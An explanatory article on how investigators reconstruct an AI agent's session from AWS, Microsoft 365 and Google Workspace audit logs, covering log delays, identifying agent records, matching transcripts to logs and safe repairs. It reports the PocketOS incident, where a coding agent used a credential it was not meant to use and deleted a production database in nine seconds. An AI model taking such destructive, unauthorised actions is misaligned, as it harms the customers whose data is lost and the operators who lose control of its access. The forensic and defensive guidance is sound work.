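Some records only appear late because their timestamps were read in the wrong time zone. Google Cloud describes a log that records 10:00 US Eastern Time without naming the time zone. Google reads it as 10:00 UTC, five hours too early, so a record that arrived within five minutes seems to have taken five hours. If many records appear late by the same whole number of hours, the time zone is the first thing to check.

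For a routine review, searching once after the usual delay and again a day later is probably enough. If someone will rely on a finding for a dismissal or a legal claim, the investigator should search again after a week, because records sometimes arrive more than a day late. The investigator should save each set of results with the time of the search. If a later search finds records from before the estimated watermark that earlier searches missed, the estimate moved forward too soon, and the investigator should wait longer before searching the next session in that log.

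## How soon can an agent's session be reconstructed from these logs?

If an agent works in AWS, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, an investigator can normally see, within about two hours, everything those services logged about its session. The session transcript shows most of the same actions immediately, but it comes from the software that runs the agent. The investigator will usually have to make some decisions, such as whether to cut off the agent's access, before the providers' logs are complete.

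### Nine seconds and eight minutes

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. The database held live data belonging to PocketOS's customers. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it had trouble with a credential, found a different one in an unrelated file, and used that to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* by Crane, the founder of PocketOS.

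Crane says the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement on 23 April, which makes the date 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date.

Faster logging could not have prevented this, because the agent needed only one API call and even an instant record would have described a deletion already under way. A delay before the deletion took effect would have been more useful. Railway's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Two days is normally long enough for an audit record to arrive, even from a slow log.

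Logging speed matters more when an attack takes several steps. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intruder who appears to have used AI and who gained administrator rights in an AWS account about eight minutes after stealing credentials on 28 November 2025. CloudTrail usually delivers records within five minutes. Even with the full five-minute delay, the records of the first calls would have arrived about three minutes before the intruder gained those rights. An automatic response could have revoked the credentials in that time, but a person probably could not have.

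### A ten-minute session in three services

The following session is invented. An agent runs from 12:00 to 12:10 and does four things:

- **12:02:** it replaces the access policy of an S3 bucket, giving itself permission to delete files there.
- **12:04:** it deletes a file from the bucket.
- **12:06:** it edits a price list in SharePoint.
- **12:09:** it moves a meeting in Google Calendar.

The customer's trail logs management events but not data events, so the policy change appears in it and the deletion doesn't. The table shows what an investigator would find in the providers' audit logs at different times if nothing is broken and each delay is at the slow end of normal: 5 minutes for CloudTrail, 90 minutes for SharePoint and two hours for Calendar.

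| Time of search | Policy change (AWS) | File deletion (AWS) | Price list (SharePoint) | Meeting (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:05 | Probably not yet visible | No record | Has not happened yet | Has not happened yet |
| 12:16 | Visible | No record | Not yet visible | Probably not yet visible |
| 13:40 | Visible | No record | Visible | Probably visible |
| 14:10 | Visible | No record | Visible | Visible |
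| Next day | Visible | No record | Visible | Visible |

The meeting may well appear much sooner than 14:10, since Google's *Calendar log events* says that entries usually appear within half an hour.

To find when the last record should arrive, the investigator adds each log's delay to the event time of the action it records and takes the latest result. Here the results are 12:07, 13:36 and 14:09, so the last record should arrive at 14:09. If the agent had not touched the calendar, the last record should have arrived at 13:36. The deletion has no arrival time because no record of it will ever arrive.

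At 12:16 the log shows that the agent gave itself permission to delete files, but it shows no deletions, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the agent never used the permission. Checking the trail's settings would correct this mistake, but waiting until the next day would not. AWS has added a page to the CloudTrail console that shows how well data event logging covers a customer's resources, though the coverage may have changed since 12:04.

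Other Microsoft logs can provide some evidence before the SharePoint record arrives. The agent's sign-in probably appears in Entra's log by 12:16. If the agent edited the price list through Microsoft Graph, and the customer has turned on the Graph activity log, the request should normally appear in that log by 12:36, an hour before the SharePoint record.

### Picking out the session's records

These logs also record everyone else's activity in the organisation, so the investigator needs a field that identifies the agent's session. The available fields differ by provider.

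On AWS, the best starting point is usually the role and the session name, a label attached to one use of a role. Both appear in each record's actor field. An AWS guide for investigators describes a break-in in which an intruder stole temporary credentials from a web server. The session name was the server's ID, so every record identified that machine. Over about an hour and a half, the intruder tried to create a user, signed in to the web console, moved to another Region and ran an AI model there. The role and session name stayed the same throughout, but an investigator who searched only the first Region would have missed the last two steps.

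Session names are most useful when each agent run has its own. If two agents run on one server and both use the server's role, their records will have the same session name, and the investigator will have to separate them some other way. AWS's hosted agents have a similar problem when several users share one role, because `sourceIdentity` identifies the user behind an action but not which of the user's sessions it came from.

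An agent can also obtain new credentials during its run, for example by taking on a second role or creating an access key. The search therefore has to follow the credentials:

1. Start with the credentials that the agent received.
2. Find every call made with them, in all Regions and services.
3. If one of those calls issued or created other credentials, add them to the search.
4. Repeat until the search finds no new credentials.

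If the call that issued the second set of credentials has not yet appeared in the log, everything the agent did with them may look like someone else's work. The whole search is therefore worth repeating later, not just the part that covers the credentials already known.

AWS also labels some requests that come from AI agents. Its own MCP servers add two labels to every request they pass on, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which is set to true, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, which names the server. Customers can use these labels in permission rules, for example to let agents read files but not delete them. AWS's training exercise *CloudTrail* shows how to tell an agent's calls from a person's by finding the second label in CloudTrail records.

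A label reliably identifies a call as an agent's, but a call without one may still have come from an agent. AWS says that the MCP servers it manages add the labels automatically, but many customers run their own, and an agent can also call AWS directly from a command line. Identifying agents' calls may get easier. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported on 2 December 2026 that AWS had previewed separate identities for individual agents.

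If the agent connects to AWS's MCP server through OAuth, CloudTrail also records the authorisation and the issue of each token, along with an identifier for the sign-in session. AWS attaches the same identifier to the API calls that follow, so an investigator can trace a call back to its sign-in.

Microsoft puts two identifiers in its access tokens. The session ID is the same for every token from one interactive sign-in, and the token ID is unique to each token. Microsoft records both in the logs for Entra sign-ins, Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Graph, so an investigator can trace an agent across these services by searching for one identifier.

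Neither identifier matches an agent session exactly. If the agent works under an employee's sign-in, a search by session ID may also return the employee's own actions. The token ID is narrower, but a long run may use several tokens. Some Exchange records that combine several actions have neither identifier, so the investigator also has to search by account and time.

Entra can also mark an identity as an agent. According to Microsoft, the `agentType` field has the value `notAgentic` for ordinary users and applications and a different value for agents. The field identifies an agent only if the customer has registered it as one, so an agent that uses an ordinary application's identity will be marked `notAgentic`.

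Even a registered agent's records can be easy to misread. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber examined the records of an agent that sent an email on behalf of a user. The sign-in record marked the application as an agent but the subject as `notAgentic`, because the subject was a person. Microsoft has no field that explicitly marks an agent as acting for someone, so Graeber inferred it from those two values. A filter that kept only records with an agent as the subject would have excluded this sign-in.

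Google labels agents differently depending on who made them. In Workspace Studio, Google calls an agent a flow. Each flow has its own OAuth client ID, which identifies an app that acts through Google's interfaces. Audit records show both the flow and the user whose authority it used (Quinney, *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio*, 2026). Records of Drive edits and Gmail messages now also include a flow identifier (Google, *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases*, 2026), but only for flows created after the change in August 2026, so older flows are harder to trace.

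In the invented session, the Calendar record has a "By an agent" field and a "User approved" field, which is true if a person approved the action and blank otherwise. However, Google so far gives an agent's name and ID only for Studio flows. To find an agent from another company, the investigator should look at the details of the application that performed the action, which include its OAuth client ID. *Workspace audit logs* (2026) announced in April that Google was adding these details to more logs, including those for Meet and Groups.

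The client ID is especially important when an app acts as a user. Afi, a backup company, tells its customers that files its software downloads appear in Google's log as if a user had downloaded them. Only the application ID distinguishes these downloads from the user's own. An agent with the same kind of access would look like an employee to anyone who read only the actor's name.

An application ID identifies the agent but not the session. If the same agent ran at 11:30 and again at 12:00, its Google records from both runs would have the same client ID. The investigator would have to separate them by event time, and the session transcript helps by showing when each run began and ended.

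### Comparing the transcript with the provider's log

At 12:05 the transcript of the invented session already contains the policy change and the deletion. CloudTrail will show the policy change at about 12:07 but will never show the deletion. The transcript can also include attempts that CloudTrail omits because they never reached the provider, such as a mistyped command or a call that the agent's software blocked. CloudTrail does list calls that the provider refused.

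The transcript also tends to contain more of the content than the audit logs do. In the break-in described by AWS, CloudTrail recorded that one call to an AI model used 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), but it did not record the text itself. The text would be in a separate log if the customer had turned on that logging. Otherwise, nobody could recover it from AWS.

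But the software that writes the transcript may lose the last few entries in a crash, and some software shortens long results. If the agent controls the machine that stores the transcript, it could alter or delete it, as it could a server's own log. The transcript can also miss side effects, such as calls from a script the agent started or from an automatic process triggered by a new file in a bucket.

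An agent's later explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than the transcript. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This may be correct, but the model produced the answer after the event. The exact command, which both Crane and Abdelwahab published, is much better evidence of what the agent did.

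The provider's log arrives late and may omit some actions, but it is independent of the agent's software. When the provider's log and the agent's own log both record an action, an investigator can be fairly confident that it took place.

AWS services return a request ID with each response, and CloudTrail stores it in the `requestID` field. If the agent's software also saves the ID, the investigator can match each call in the transcript to its CloudTrail record. Without it, the investigator has to compare the operation, resource and time, which may not be enough to tell the calls apart if the agent made the same call several times in a second.

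Graeber's example shows that such a match can also correct a record. The Microsoft 365 audit record and the Graph activity record of the email had the same `ClientRequestId`. The audit record gave the recipient and subject, but its IP address belonged to Microsoft, so an investigator could not have told from that record alone where the email came from. The Graph record gave the IP address that the request actually came from, which also appeared in the sign-in record.

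The agent signed in at 15:26:45 and sent the email 20 seconds later. The sign-in record became available in Log Analytics at 15:28:55, nearly two minutes after the email was sent. The token's stated issue time was 15:21:45, exactly five minutes before the sign-in. Because the difference is so round, it looks deliberate rather than the result of a clock error, but it makes the issue time a poor guide to when the agent signed in.

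When the transcript and the log disagree, there is often more than one explanation:

| Transcript | Provider's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Successful call | No record | The record is late, the provider does not log the action, the search missed it, or the agent's software wrongly reported success |
| Call that timed out | Successful action | The provider carried out the request, but the reply did not arrive |
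| One call | Two records | The software sent the request again, or the provider delivered one record twice |
| No call | Action under the agent's credentials | A script or automatic process made the call, someone else has the credentials, or the transcript is incomplete |
| Call with certain contents | Same call with different contents | The software changed the request before sending it, or shortened it in the transcript |

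An agent that treats a timeout as a failure may repeat the request and create two servers or send two emails. Request IDs help distinguish a repeated request from a duplicate log record, because a repeated request normally gets a new ID, while a duplicate record keeps the old one.

An action that appears only in the provider's log is the most urgent of these cases because someone may have stolen the credentials. A legitimate script is often the more likely explanation, but the investigator can revoke the credentials first and look for the script afterwards.

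The significance of a missing record depends on when the investigator looks. In the invented session, it would be normal to find no record of the SharePoint edit at 12:16. If the record were still missing the next day, there would be good reason to suspect a fault or a coverage gap. By 14:10, three of the four actions should match. The fourth, a deletion, appears only in the transcript. The trail's settings explain why it has no record, and the file's absence supports the transcript.

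### What to do before the log arrives

Some steps do not depend on the missing records, and the investigator can take them at 12:16 or even 12:05.

The first is to cut off the agent's access. Under Microsoft's guidance for a stolen token, the administrator revokes all active sessions and tokens before using the logs to find out what happened. Google lets administrators suspend all Studio flows or withdraw one permission, such as access to Drive, from a single flow. They can open these controls directly from an audit record, although flows created before August 2026 do not appear there yet.

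The agent in the example has separate credentials for AWS, Microsoft and Google, and revoking one set leaves the others working. In the PocketOS case, an agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for managing web domains and never meant the agent to use. Revoking only the agent's assigned credentials would have left that one active. The investigator should therefore search the transcript for other credentials the agent found. Before revoking anything, the investigator should also write down the access keys and session names, which they will need for the later search.

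Revoking an agent's access by mistake usually does little harm, since someone can restart the agent, but it can leave a job half finished. If the agent was moving files and had deleted some originals before the copies were complete, someone will have to check the files by hand.

The investigator can also check the bucket's policy, the list of files, the price list and the calendar directly. This takes a few minutes and reveals most of the damage, including the deletion that has no record. It does not show who made each change, or whether the agent changed something and then changed it back.

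The provider may also display wrong information. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS deletion made some backups look unavailable in Railway's web interface, but Railway still had them. Crane still had no answer from Railway more than 30 hours after the deletion, and PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway recovered the database after two days. If a backup seems to be missing, it is worth asking the provider before treating the data as lost.

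Before repairing anything, the investigator should save a copy of each affected resource, because the repair will overwrite some of the evidence. In the example, this means saving the bucket's current policy, the current price list and the meeting details, along with the transcript. The investigator can also use these copies to reverse the repair if it turns out to be wrong.

Other decisions should wait for the log if they can. They include:

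- telling customers or managers that the agent did nothing else
- restoring a whole database or folder to an earlier state
- deleting the server on which the agent ran, which may hold the only record of its commands
- deciding that a particular employee was responsible.

Continuing harm is an exception. If the agent has given an outside account access to customer data, the investigator should block that account at once. But restoring all the old settings can cause new damage.

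### An undo that erases a later change

Suppose the investigator in the example decides to reverse the agent's policy change. A colleague has also been working on the same bucket:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:02 | The agent replaces the bucket's policy and gives itself permission to delete files |
| 12:13 | A colleague adds a rule that blocks a contractor whose password has leaked |
| 12:16 | The investigator sees only the agent's change in the log and restores the policy from before 12:02 |
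| 12:18 | The record of the colleague's change arrives |

A new bucket policy replaces the entire old one, so the investigator's repair removes both the agent's permission and the rule that blocked the contractor. From 12:16, anyone with the leaked password can use the contractor's access again. Although every record arrived within the normal five minutes, the log was two minutes too late to prevent this.

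The investigator could have avoided this by reading the current policy just before changing it. The transcript shows the exact policy the agent set at 12:02, so if the current policy is different, it has changed since then. The safer repair is to remove only the agent's permission.

A small risk remains, because the colleague could change the resource in the seconds between the investigator's read and write. Some services can prevent this by accepting a change only if the resource has not changed since the caller read it. Otherwise, the investigator can ask colleagues not to change the resource for a few minutes, then read it again after the repair.

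This problem is worse with slower logs. An investigator who restores the old price list at 12:30 may erase an edit a salesperson made at 12:20, which might not reach the audit log until 13:50. SharePoint's version history, if it is on, is a much better place to check for recent edits than the audit log. Restoring a whole database is riskier still. PocketOS's customers worked from the old backup for about two days, so any bookings they entered in that time would have been missing from the database Railway recovered.

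### When the delay matters little

Arguably, none of these delays matters much. If a manager reviews the week's agent sessions every Monday, it makes no difference whether a record took five minutes or 90 to arrive. If so, customers should spend their money on logging more actions and keeping the records longer.

The argument is right about routine reviews, most work on the causes of an incident, and actions that are too fast to interrupt. The PocketOS outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing. A 90-minute log delay would have been 5% of that, and the data was gone from the live system after nine seconds anyway. For the Monday reviewer of the invented session, the unlogged deletion is a far bigger problem than the two-hour wait for the calendar record.

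Log delay matters when someone can still change the outcome. If an agent is halfway through a long run, or has exposed data that outsiders can still download, an earlier record lets people respond sooner. With a delay of 90 minutes, nobody could have used the log to stop the eight-minute intrusion. Delay also matters when someone is about to make a repair, as in the case of the colleague's lost rule.

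A customer can therefore treat agents differently according to what they can do. For an agent that only drafts documents, a review the next day is probably enough. An agent that can change permissions or delete data needs automatic alerts from the fastest available log, and access limits that don't depend on logs.
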